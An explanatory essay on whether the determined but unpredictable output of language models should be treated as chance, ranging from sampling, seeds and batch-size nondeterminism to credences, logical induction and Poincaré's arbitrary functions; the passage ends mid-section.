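# Should the unpredictable behaviour of a deterministic AI system be treated as chance?

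## What it means for an AI model to be deterministic yet unpredictable

A system is deterministic if the same starting state and inputs always give the same result. It is unpredictable if nobody can foresee that result with the knowledge and computing power they have. AI models are usually both. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are fixed programs once their training ends, yet they still surprise the people who built them. Anyone who has to plan around such a program, such as a developer deciding whether to release it, needs a way to reason about behaviour that is already determined but that they cannot foresee. One option is to treat it as chance, like the roll of a die. Decision theorists, philosophers and safety engineers disagree about whether that is sound, and their answers depend partly on where the unpredictability comes from.

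### From text to scores to words

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, it calculates a score for every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A higher score means the token is a better fit to come next. The scores depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, describes the calculation as a long chain of multiplications and sums with no random step. The same text, weights and arithmetic therefore produce the same scores.

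Separate software, the decoder, then picks a token. It first converts the scores into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is a setting called the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal use a toy customer-support system with four possible next steps, which they treat as single tokens: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). The same four scores give quite different probabilities at different temperatures:

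| Next step | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The lower the temperature, the more probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring token. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so most software simply picks the highest-scoring token every time.

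At temperatures above zero, the decoder samples. The four probabilities for temperature 1 fit end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with "look up" covering 0 to 0.637, "escalate" 0.637 to 0.839, "ask" 0.839 to 0.981, and "deny" the rest. The decoder draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it, so a draw of 0.70 selects "escalate". The draws come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic rule whose output an observer with limited computing power cannot tell from random numbers. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series of draws.

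This makes even sampled text deterministic. If the seed is fixed, the first draw is the same on every run (one execution of the model on one task), so the first token is the same. The decoder adds that token to the text, so the scores for the next token are also the same, and so on through the answer. *EigenAI* (2026), which presents a system for reproducible AI services, reports a test on two machines with the same type of graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic, in which 10,000 runs matched down to the last bit. A different type of GPU shifted the scores by roughly one ten-millionth. Agreement is still high when the set-ups are less closely matched. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), one party recomputed another's tokens with a shared seed, and over 98% of them matched. Rounding differences in the scores accounted for the rest.

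So the 0.202 for "escalate" describes draws across many seeds. For the one seed in use, the case is either escalated or not. Statisticians tend to start with the randomness. Dobriban (2025), for example, defines a generative model in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* as a learned probability distribution from which one can sample. Setting the temperature to zero makes generation deterministic but, as he adds in a footnote, doesn't make the answers any more correct; a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

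### The same request, a thousand times

At temperature 0, a language model does not pick tokens at random, so a thousand identical requests should return the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, is the best-known evidence that they often do not.

The team gave Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

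The variation originates in rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition affects the sum. In the team's example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. For language models, it is mostly wrong to blame the variation on GPUs adding numbers in an unpredictable order as thousands of parallel operations finish at different times. The team ran one matrix multiplication on a GPU a thousand times and got the same bits every time. The mistaken explanation was widespread, and the programmer Simon Willison writes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short note with the same title as the team's post, that he had believed it.

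A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch and processes them at once. Its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an answer can change with the number of other people using the service at that moment. Someone with the full list of incoming requests could reproduce every output, so the system is deterministic from inside the data centre, but individual users don't have that list.

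Rewriting the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition stays the same whatever the batch size made all 1,000 answers identical, but it also slowed the model. In a separate test on a much smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repaired version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that, in a popular serving program, output for a whole batch of eleven requests fell by 56% when even one of them needed a repeatable answer.

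The slowdown has been shrinking since then. *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable output by padding batches to controlled shapes instead, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than with the rewritten routines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a major Chinese model, reports building batch-proof routines into it with minimal overhead. According to *Detent* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have a mode built on the Thinking Machines work. Most of these figures come from people promoting their own systems, but they all suggest that the slowdown is getting smaller. Developers can remove this particular kind of variation if they accept somewhat slower output, so leaving it in is increasingly a choice to favour speed.

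### Where the surprise comes from

Computer scientists had already drawn the general lesson of the batch-size case for ordinary software. In *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) dispute an argument they often encounter, that software is deterministic, therefore not random, and therefore not open to statistical treatment. (Safety engineers have long disagreed about whether failure rates make sense for software, and a later section discusses that dispute.) They reply that the argument confuses determinism with predictability. Their examples, together with the evidence on language models, suggest three ways in which a deterministic system can surprise its planners.

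One reason a deterministic system can be unpredictable is that its planners do not know everything the result depends on. Users may type things nobody anticipated, or the server may hold some state that is not included in the request. Ladkin and colleagues list demanding conditions for real software to give the same output for the same input, including no intermittent hardware faults, no stored memory from earlier sessions, and no connection even to a clock. Commercial AI services break several of these conditions by design. To save work, servers keep intermediate results from earlier requests in a cache. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a test of how the cache affects the answers. The experimenters ran 80 multi-step tasks in which a model calls software tools. To rule out other common causes of variation, they sent requests one at a time, in a fixed order, with a fixed seed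 and temperature 0. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse of cached results was switched off. When it was on, the cached and recomputed versions of a task differed in 37.4% of cases for one model at ordinary precision, and in 82.5% once the model's weights were compressed to four bits each. Each version reproduced exactly when the experimenters restored the cache to its earlier state, so the server was deterministic given the state of the cache, which users could not see.

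A planner can also know every input and still have no way to work out the result with less computation than running the program takes. Pseudorandom generators are designed to be like this. Anyone with the code and the seed could in principle trace the output by hand, but Ladkin and colleagues point out that a good generator makes this infeasible with any reasonable amount of computing power. Language models were not designed to be opaque, but nobody has a general shortcut for predicting their output, and Dobriban notes that rigorous analysis so far covers only individual components. Running the model shows what it does with any one prompt, but there are too many possible prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just twenty tokens. Hydari and Iqbal give this figure for possible answers, and it applies equally to possible prompts.

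The remaining source is sensitivity to tiny differences. A short rule shows how bad this can get. Ladkin and colleagues mention a formula of the mathematical biologist Robert May, in which x becomes λx(1−x) again and again. Set λ to 4 and start from 0.3. The next values are 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.99434…, and nothing about them is random. Now suppose the starting value is off by 1 part in 10^16, roughly the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. To see what becomes of the error, write x as sin²a for some angle a. Then

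$$4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2 a\,\cos^2 a = \sin^2(2a)$$

so each step just doubles the angle, and doubles any error in the angle with it. After 10 steps the error has grown about a thousandfold, to 10^−13, which is still nothing. After 30 steps it is near 10^−7, and after 40 near 10^−4. After 53 steps it has grown by a factor of 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, which makes it as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. From there on, the calculated value carries no information about the true one. Better measurement helps very little: a thousand times more precision at the start buys ten more steps.

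Language models are sensitive to tiny changes only in some cases, so calling them chaotic in the same way would be an overstatement. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made minute changes to the numbers that encode a prompt and measured the effect on the model's internal state. Most changes had no effect, and the median effect was exactly zero, but a few had effects that were large relative to their size. With bigger changes, real differences in the input outweighed the rounding noise. Sensitivity mattered most where two candidate tokens were nearly tied. The researchers adjusted the prompt "The capital of France is" to produce such a near-tie, then shifted it across a grid in steps of 10^−10. In about 16% of cases, two neighbouring points on the grid gave different top tokens. Because the researchers created this tie on purpose, the result does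 not show how often ties occur in ordinary use.

Gond and colleagues generated 350 answers one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens each. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched to the end. Once one token differed, the rest seldom matched again. Their measure compares wording, so it would count two answers with the same content in different words as diverged. A language model therefore behaves less like May's formula than like a process that repeats itself exactly for long stretches, with occasional points where it can diverge. In a chat, a different token may mean "New York City" in place of "Queens". In a system that acts on its own output, Hydari and Iqbal note, it can mean a different database query or an escalated complaint.

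Each source of unpredictability has a different remedy. A planner who lacks facts about the server can record them, and one who lacks a result can run the system to get it. If the difficulty is sensitivity, an approximate model doesn't help near a point where a small difference changes the outcome, and the planner needs an exact copy. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how much that copy has to match. Results were identical bit for bit once the GPU type, software versions, number format and division of work between chips were all the same, but changing the batch size could still alter them.

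### Four words for probability, and a blurred line

"The model might do that" can mean several things, and the rest of the argument depends on distinguishing them. A chance is a probability that belongs to a process in the world, whatever anyone believes about it. A credence is how strongly a person believes something. A frequency is the share of cases in a series in which an event occurs. Expected value uses such numbers in a decision by multiplying the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

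Ladkin and colleagues illustrate credence with a jar of Smarties. The number of orange sweets in the jar is already settled, so no chance is involved, yet people can sensibly bet on it, and the odds they accept reveal their credences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey made this idea rigorous in 1926. Their second example is more awkward because it uses a die, which most people associate with chance. A robot hand tosses the die in a closed room while spectators watch through a window. Physics fixes how it will land from the moment of release, so a spectator who films that moment and has enough computing power can bet with certainty. If filming is forbidden, the toss becomes a game of chance again, although only what the spectators can find out has changed. Ladkin and colleagues conclude that calling the result a property of the die is like blaming a road accident on a property of the cars. Even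 so, determined tosses like these settle into steady frequencies, and some philosophers build a whole theory on that fact, as a later section explains.

The Feynman experiment shows why frequencies need the same care. "New York City" came up 8 times in 1,000, but that 0.8% describes the model and a busy server together during one experiment, not the model's own chance of giving that answer. The answers split because batch sizes varied, and batch sizes depended on how the requests happened to bunch up. On a server that handled one request at a time, the share should be either 0% or 100%.

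Engineers and statisticians usually distinguish aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced by further study. This line is hard to draw for a fixed model. The sampling draw looks aleatory unless the seed is known. Server load looks aleatory to a customer, but the operator can look it up in a log file. A flaw in the weights is epistemic by definition, since the weights can be inspected, but if finding it would take more runs than is practical, calling the uncertainty "reducible" is of little use. Strictly, no aleatory uncertainty remains once the weights, input, seed and server state are all fixed, but in practice the label depends on who is asking and what they can feasibly find out.

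Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, also find the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty "too crude" for language models. They attribute the aleatory part to language, because an open-ended prompt has many good answers and no amount of training will reduce them to one. That is true, but it has nothing to do with seeds or servers. They propose sorting uncertainty instead by where it enters: the input, the model's parameters (its weights), the token scores or the decoding. This can help an engineer find the cause of erratic answers, but it is less help in deciding whether to treat an unknown as chance, because a finished model's weights do not vary and a seed fixes the decoding.

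A simple decision makes the difficulty concrete, and the sections that follow return to it. A developer has finished training a model and must either release it or withhold it. Releasing it is worth +10 if the model is sound and −100 if it has a serious hidden flaw. Withholding it is worth 0. The units are arbitrary; what matters is that the possible loss is ten times the possible gain. If p is the probability of a flaw, the expected value of release is

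$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

which is zero when p is 1/11, or about 9%. At 5% the release is worth +4.5 on average, and at 20% it is worth −12.

The model's weights are fixed and either contain the flaw or don't, so the chance of the flaw is already 0 or 1. There is only this one model, so there is no obvious series in which to count a frequency. That leaves p as the developer's credence. The formula works for any kind of probability, so it gives the same result for a 5% credence about a settled fact as for a 5% chance of winning a lottery.

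## The view that any ignorance can be given a probability

Bayesians think the formula correctly leaves out where p comes from, because they take a probability to measure what somebody does not know. On this view, a flaw already present in the weights is unknown in the same way as the result of tomorrow's coin toss, so it needs no special treatment.

The view goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, a determinist and one of the founders of probability theory. He imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle, and so was uncertain of nothing. He thought people need probabilities because they know less than that. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, like Ramsey before him, measured this kind of probability by the bets a person would accept. De Finetti wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that it exists only in people's heads. In 1954 the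 statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences and proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned one probability to each event and picked the option with the highest expected value. These accounts of probability apply whether or not the event is already determined.

### Why credences should add up

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some event happens. If a developer is equally willing to buy or sell that ticket for $10, her credence in the event is 10%. Ramsey and de Finetti argued that credences measured this way must obey the rules of probability, because someone whose credences break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

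Suppose the developer trained her model on one of two data files and does not know which. One file might have taught it to leak private data, the other to write insecure code, so the model has at most one of these flaws. Her credence is 10% for the leak and 10% for the insecure code, but 30% for "one or the other". A bookmaker sells her a ticket on "one or the other" for $30 and buys a ticket on each flaw from her for $10 apiece, which leaves her $10 down.

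| | Model leaks data | Model writes insecure code | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Ticket she bought | +$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| Tickets she sold | −$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

If her credence for "one or the other" were 15%, the bookmaker would reverse every trade and take $5. Only a credence of 20% protects her from a sure loss. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they call credences that rule one out coherent. The bookmaker in this example knows nothing about the model. The weights already determine the model's answer, but that doesn't change any entry in the table.

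The argument is only about consistency. Credences of 1%, 1% and 2% would be just as consistent as 10%, 10% and 20%, and could be badly wrong. The argument also assumes that she would buy and sell at the same price, which many people refuse to do when they don't know the odds (a later section is about them).

### Chance and credence in one sum

Savage's approach also shows why a planner can put credences and chances into the same calculation. The developer might choose between two bets with the same prize, one that pays if her model is flawed and one that pays if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100. If she is indifferent between them when five of the balls are red, her credence in the flaw is 5%, and she can treat it like a 5% chance when she bets.

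In the earlier example, release is worth +10 if all goes well and −100 if the model fails seriously. Three developers face this decision. The first has a model with no known flaw, but a physically random event has a 5% chance of making it fail. The second has 5% credence in a hidden flaw that would certainly cause failure. The third has 50% credence in a flaw that would cause failure with a chance of 10%, so the overall probability of failure is again 5% (0.5 × 0.1). For all three, the earlier formula gives +4.5, and release is right whenever the probability of failure is below 1/11, whether that probability is a chance, a credence or a product of the two.

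This holds if the developers must decide now. If they can wait, the second developer could look for the flaw before deciding, but the first could not find out by inspection how a random event will turn out.

### Two lotteries

In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett compares two lotteries to test whether it should matter that an outcome is already settled. In the first, the organisers sell the tickets and then draw the winner. In the second, they draw the winning ticket, keep the result secret, and then sell the tickets. Dennett thinks the two lotteries are equally good, though some people feel that the second is worse because most buyers are paying for a ticket that has already lost. With a million tickets and a prize of $500,000, a ticket is worth 50 cents on average in either lottery, so a buyer who paid extra for the later draw would gain nothing.

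He seems right about the buyer, as long as the result stays secret. An early draw gives someone a chance to peek, and a ticket is worth less if other buyers may know the winning number. A model's weights are more like the early draw, because the answer already exists and someone may be able to find it.

The same disagreement comes up in the online forum post *Randomness vs. Ignorance*, which calls uncertainty random if it is about which of many similar situations one is in, as with a die roll, and ignorance if the answer is the same every time anyone asks, as with the existence of a god. Uncertainty about a hidden flaw in a particular model would be ignorance on this definition. A commenter replies that both kinds are ignorance. When someone shakes a die in an opaque cup and slams it down, the uncertainty does not change in kind when the die stops, and Bayes' theorem works the same before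 and after. The post's author concedes that one can see it this way but finds the distinction useful, because people cannot tell similar situations apart finely enough and have to group them. That is a good reason to keep track of where uncertainty comes from, but not a reason for the buyer to pay a different price.

The fact that an outcome was already settled may still matter to the people who lose. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann argues that losers are owed a reason to accept the outcome, and that this requires both equal chances beforehand and a result that could easily have gone the other way. An ordinary lottery passes this test, but many lotteries based only on people's ignorance do not. For example, a scarce medicine might be given to one of two patients according to whether the millionth digit of π is odd. Neither patient knows the digit, but the loser could never have won. Someone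 harmed by a flaw that was in the weights from the start might have a similar complaint about fairness, which the developer's 1/11 threshold does not take into account.

### Does ignorance supply a number?

Critics of the Bayesian view have long asked where a number like the developer's 5% credence comes from. One early critic was the Cambridge mathematician Robert Leslie Ellis, who rejected the idea that ignorance could be a source of probabilities. In a paper he read in 1842, he based them instead on the regularity of long series of trials.

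His target was a rule that Laplace had relied on: if you have no reason to favour any of several possibilities, give them equal probabilities. John Maynard Keynes later called it the principle of indifference, and Odegard (2010), in *Ignorance and Equiprobability*, notes that the first of the three principles Keynes put under that name was Bernoulli's. The trouble is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Here is what happens to a developer who knows nothing about her model and follows the rule:

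| How she lists the possibilities | Probability of a flaw | Value of release |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, or flawed | 1/2 | −45 |
| Sound, or one of three kinds of flaw (leaks data, writes insecure code, deceives users) | 3/4 | −72.5 |
| Eleven harmless ways to handle a dangerous request (refuse, ask why, suggest something safer and so on), or one harmful way | 1/12 | +0.83 |

She has the same information in every row, but according to the last row she should release the model, and according to the others she should not.

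Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. Suppose two flaws, leaking data and writing insecure code, cannot occur together, and someone has no idea whether a model has the first and no idea whether it has the second. Then she also has no idea whether it has one or the other, so complete ignorance should give all three possibilities the same value. But because the flaws cannot occur together, their probabilities add up, and the value would have to equal twice itself. Only zero does, and zero would mean she was sure the model had neither flaw.

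One Bayesian reply is that deciding without probabilities is worse than assigning them. In the blog post *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Schwarz doubts that anybody is ever really unable to assign probabilities, and thinks the rules for deciding without them are terrible. The best known is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Schwarz imagines two people who come across a discarded plastic bag in a park. One offers the other a bet that loses a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, and wins a million pounds if it doesn't. Someone who follows maximin turns this down, because losing a penny is worse than losing nothing. In the release example, following maximin means withholding every model that might conceivably have a flaw, however good the evidence that it doesn't.

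Maximin might just be a bad rule, so Schwarz turns to a result by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who lists five conditions that a rule for deciding under ignorance should apparently meet and proves that no rule can meet them all. Three bets with the same prize illustrate the conflict. Bet A pays if the model is flawed, bet B pays if it is sound, and bet C pays only if it is sound and brief. With no information to favour "flawed" or "sound", A and B look equally good. There is also no information to favour "flawed" or "sound and brief", so A and C look equally good. It follows that B and C are equally good. But B is clearly better, because it pays whenever C does and also when the model is sound and wordy.

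We have to give up at least one of five things: the symmetry between possibilities, the assumption that splitting one of them makes no difference, the preference for a bet that never does worse and sometimes does better, the assumption that preferences are transitive, or the assumption that they do not depend on what else is on offer. Schwarz admits that philosophers have challenged several of these and that giving up the one about splitting is not obviously terrible. So the result does not prove that every rule is bad, but it does show that people who refuse to use probabilities still face the problem of dividing up the possibilities.

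Gustafsson would keep Laplace's rule and look for the correct way to divide up the possibilities. He would separate two states whenever someone could reasonably prefer an outcome in one to the same option's outcome in the other. Schwarz objects with a case in which you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can bet on whether the next one is black. There are more ways to be non-black than to be black, and all of them could matter to somebody, so the rule seems to favour betting against black. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model had passed 1,000 tests would expect it to fail the next, since there are more ways to fail than to pass. Schwarz is more hopeful about the philosopher Roger White's proposal that two possibilities are equally probable only when the evidence is neutral between them. But he points out that this is no longer a rule for deciding without probabilities, because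 it is a rule about which credences to adopt.

Ramsey and de Finetti have a simpler answer, since they never claimed that ignorance determines a probability. For them, a credence is how strongly a particular person believes something given everything that person knows, and the main requirement is that credences be coherent. A real developer knows how earlier models turned out and how this one was trained, so she isn't in the complete ignorance that the table assumes.

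People who start with different credences can also move closer together as evidence comes in. The three developers in the table start with probabilities of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/12 that the model is flawed. If a test catches nine flawed models in ten and never raises a false alarm, then by Bayes' theorem each pass divides the odds of a flaw by ten. If the model passes two such tests, and the second does not share the first one's blind spots, the three probabilities fall to about 1%, 3% and 0.1%. All are below 1/11, so all three developers release. This requires them to agree on how good the tests are, and if no informative test exists, their probabilities don't change.

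The objection succeeds against Laplace's rule, since the developer cannot work out p by counting possibilities. It is weaker against the idea that she needs a credence, because she has to either release the model or withhold it. If she accepts the payoffs and releases it, she is acting as if p were below 1/11, whether or not she writes down a number.

### Uncertainty about what a computation will output

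Probability theory itself poses a different problem, because it does not allow a perfectly coherent reasoner to be unsure of anything that follows by arithmetic. If the seed and the server's state are fixed, the model's answer to a given prompt follows by arithmetic from its weights and input.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, show why with a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That is a mathematical truth, so it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Whenever A implies B, probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Hence

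$$\Pr(\text{the digit is 7}) \ge \Pr(1+1=2) = 1$$

If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives a probability of 0. Either way, nobody who follows the rules exactly can put the probability at 10%. For a developer who has the weights on disk, "the model gives a harmful answer to this prompt" is the same sort of statement, so her credence of 5% breaks the rules that the betting argument was meant to justify.

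The conflict arises only for things a person could work out by thinking, such as a digit of π, and not for facts about the world, such as the result of a coin toss nobody saw. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed it by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a fix that keeps most of the theory. Under ordinary probability theory a person must be certain of every logical truth, but Hacking required certainty only about statements the person knows to be logical truths. On his version, all ten values of the 87,653rd digit of π are possible for a person until they have worked it out.

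The betting argument needs the same adjustment. Suppose the developer pays $5 for a ticket that pays $100 if the model answers a certain prompt harmfully, and it doesn't. Her loss was mathematically certain from the start, but so was the loss of most buyers in the lottery with the early draw, and nobody thinks they were irrational. It would be irrational, however, for her to accept bets that lose in every case she still regards as possible.

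This allows someone to be unsure about a calculation but gives little guidance on how unsure to be. Someone could, for no reason, give 90% to the digit being a 9 without breaking the revised rules, as long as their credences for the ten digits added up to one. Garrabrant and colleagues tried to improve on this.

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices in a market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents is a credence of 50%. Each day a slow, reliable process publishes some newly proved theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders buy or sell at those prices. The traders are computer programs, and the number of steps they can take on day n is bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. This rules out strategies that need to finish an enormous calculation first.

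Prices are bad if a trader can exploit them, which means making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof comes out on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $5 by then. From that day on, each new share costs 50 cents and pays $1, so the profit grows forever. The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader with limited computing time can exploit the prices. This is the same betting argument as before, except that the bookmaker can't use mathematical facts that would take too long to work out. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, also gives the main result that a computable way of setting prices meets the criterion, whatever process supplies the proofs.

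One consequence bears directly on whether to treat a deterministic output as chance. Take a series of statements that are easy to write down but hard to check, such as "this digit of π is a 7" for digits further and further out. Suppose a share p of the statements is true in the long run, and no affordable method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out a part of the series where the share is different. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a series pseudorandom with frequency p. If φ_n is the nth statement and P_n(φ_n) its price on day n, they prove that

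$$P_n(\varphi_n) - p \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

Assuming the digits of π are this hard to predict, the price approaches 10 cents. The proof is that otherwise a trader could make unlimited profit. If the price kept dropping to 7 cents, for example, the trader could buy a share each time. A hundred shares would cost $7 and about ten would pay out $1 each, for a profit of $3. The price for each digit still goes to $1 or zero once someone has calculated that digit.

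Applied loosely to a model, this view means that if 2% of its answers to a long list of prompts are harmful, and nobody has the resources to tell which, then 2% is a sensible credence that the next answer will be harmful. That credence stops being sensible once there is a practical way to do better. If prompts in one language fail 10% of the time, anyone who still offers bets on them at 2% will lose money to a trader who has noticed. On this account, it is reasonable to treat determined behaviour as chance if nobody with the same resources as the person assigning the probability can find a pattern in it.

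Even then, the outcomes need not behave like separate coin tosses. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a series of statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether one very distant digit of π is even. The right credence for each statement is 50%, and a stronger version of the theorem gives that value, but the billion statements in the tenth block all share one outcome. A flaw that affects a whole family of prompts would likewise produce failures that occur together.

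Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It lists all possible time-limited traders, adding more each day, caps what each can lose, and merges them into one giant trader. Then it tries possible price lists one by one until it finds one that lets the giant trader gain almost nothing (at most 2^−n dollars on day n, so the total always stays below a dollar). To check a single price list, it has to consider every combination of true and false for the statements involved. With 50 statements, there are about 10^15 combinations.

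The other problem is that the guarantees hold only in the long run, which a faster computer would not change. No program can calculate in advance how long the price of a provable statement will take to get close to $1, because such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable, and that is known to be impossible. The algorithm also cannot direct its computation to the question that matters for a decision. The developer wants to know whether one particular model has a serious flaw, but the theorem does not guarantee anything about the price of a single statement on a particular day. To get a number from it, she would first have to place her model in a series of similar ones.

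## The view that only stable frequencies justify talk of chance

Some thinkers talk about chance only when there is a series of similar cases. Like Ellis, they think we cannot learn from ignorance alone how often something will happen. But they hold that some fully determined processes produce frequencies so steady that people can plan by them, even when they cannot predict any single case. On this view, the developer should ask whether her model's behaviour produces such steady frequencies.

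### What chance is besides ignorance

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré was a determinist, as Laplace had been. In *Chance*, Poincaré (1908) gives reasons to doubt a view like Laplace's, that chance is nothing more than "the measure of our ignorance". The first shepherds who watched the stars did not know the laws of astronomy, but they would hardly have said that the stars moved by chance. Physicists, however, derive simple and accurate laws about gases by assuming that the molecules move at random. If chance were only ignorance, a physicist would have to say that he can answer questions about gases because he does not know how the molecules move.

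His best example is a life insurance company. The manager does not know when any customer will die, but he relies on averages and pays his shareholders a dividend every year. Suppose an indiscreet doctor tells him, once the customers have signed their policies, how long each of them will live. The manager is no longer ignorant, and the dividends stay exactly the same. They cannot have been a result of his ignorance. (If the doctor had come before the signing, the manager could have turned away the sick, so it still matters when someone learns the facts.)

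Poincaré divides phenomena whose laws are unknown into two groups. Probability gives correct averages for the first group, and these remain correct when people learn more about the causes, but nobody can say anything useful about the second until they find the law. He finds two main features in the first group: tiny causes with large effects, and causes so complicated that they mix everything up.

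### The wheel

Poincaré illustrates tiny causes with a needle that spins ten or twenty times around a dial with a hundred sectors, alternately red and black. Changing the force of the push by a thousandth or less makes the needle stop in the next sector, and no one can control a push that finely.

This explains why nobody can predict the colour, but not why red comes up half the time. In his textbook *Calcul des probabilités*, Poincaré (1912) proves that it does, using a spinning wheel instead of a needle. The starting speed determines how far the wheel turns, so a spread of starting speeds gives a spread of total angles. A curve f(θ) represents this spread, and the area under any stretch of it is the probability that the wheel stops within that range of angles. Nobody knows the curve's shape, but the proof assumes only that it is continuous and never steeper than some limit M.

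Now cut the area under the curve into strips of width ε, one for each sector the wheel passes, and colour them red and black in turn. The probability of red is the total area of the red strips. Compare a red strip with the black one beside it. Together they are 2ε wide, so the height of the curve changes by at most 2Mε across the pair, and the two areas differ by at most 2Mε². If the wheel never turns further than A, there are A/2ε such pairs. Adding up the differences gives

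$$|\Pr(\text{red})-\Pr(\text{black})| \;\le\; \frac{A}{2\varepsilon}\times 2M\varepsilon^2 \;=\; MA\varepsilon$$

which shrinks towards zero as the sectors get narrower.

Suppose the wheel never turns more than 20 times and is most likely to stop after about 10 turns, with the probability falling steadily on either side. The curve is then a triangle with a slope of 0.01. With a hundred sectors, a red sector around the fifth turn has a probability of 0.0005005 and the next black one 0.0005015, a difference of a fifth of one percent. Past the tenth turn, each red sector is instead slightly more likely than the next black one. The table gives the limits for this curve and any other with the same M and A.

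| Sectors on the wheel | Largest possible gap between red and black | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 45% to 55% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 49% to 51% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 49.9% to 50.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 49.99% to 50.01% |

Mathematicians call this the method of arbitrary functions because almost any function f gives the same answer. Two people with different ideas of how hard the wheel is spun will still agree on the probability of each colour.

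As Poincaré says, the method requires some knowledge of the curve. If a machine spins the wheel with nearly the same force every time, so that the stopping point varies by only a small fraction of a sector, the curve is a narrow spike and M is enormous. The limit on the gap is then useless, and the wheel stops on the same colour again and again. Fixing the seed and the state of the server has much the same effect on a language model.

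The other feature, complicated mixing, is at work when someone shuffles cards. Poincaré gives a proof for a pack of two. Each shuffle keeps the order with probability p₁ and swaps it with probability p₂. A player wins a shilling if the cards end up in their original order and loses one if they don't. After n shuffles the bet is worth, on average,

$$(p_1-p_2)^n$$

shillings. Even a clumsy dealer who keeps the order 90% of the time brings this down to about 0.11 after ten shuffles and to almost nothing after fifty, so a player does not need to know the dealer's habits. The exception is a dealer who always keeps the order (or always swaps it), because then no amount of shuffling mixes anything.

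Poincaré concludes from this that the laws of chance fail when a process preserves something of its starting state, and he applies this rule to people as well. The French mathematician Condorcet had tried to calculate how many jurors it would take to make a wrongful verdict practically impossible. Poincaré rejects such calculations because jurors do not decide independently. They influence one another and tend to follow whoever goes first. He does not think a verdict is a matter of chance just because its causes are obscure and complicated.

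### Whether this is real chance

The wheel stops on red about half the time. Philosophers disagree about whether red also has a one-half chance on a particular spin, as a fact about the world, when the push has already determined the colour.

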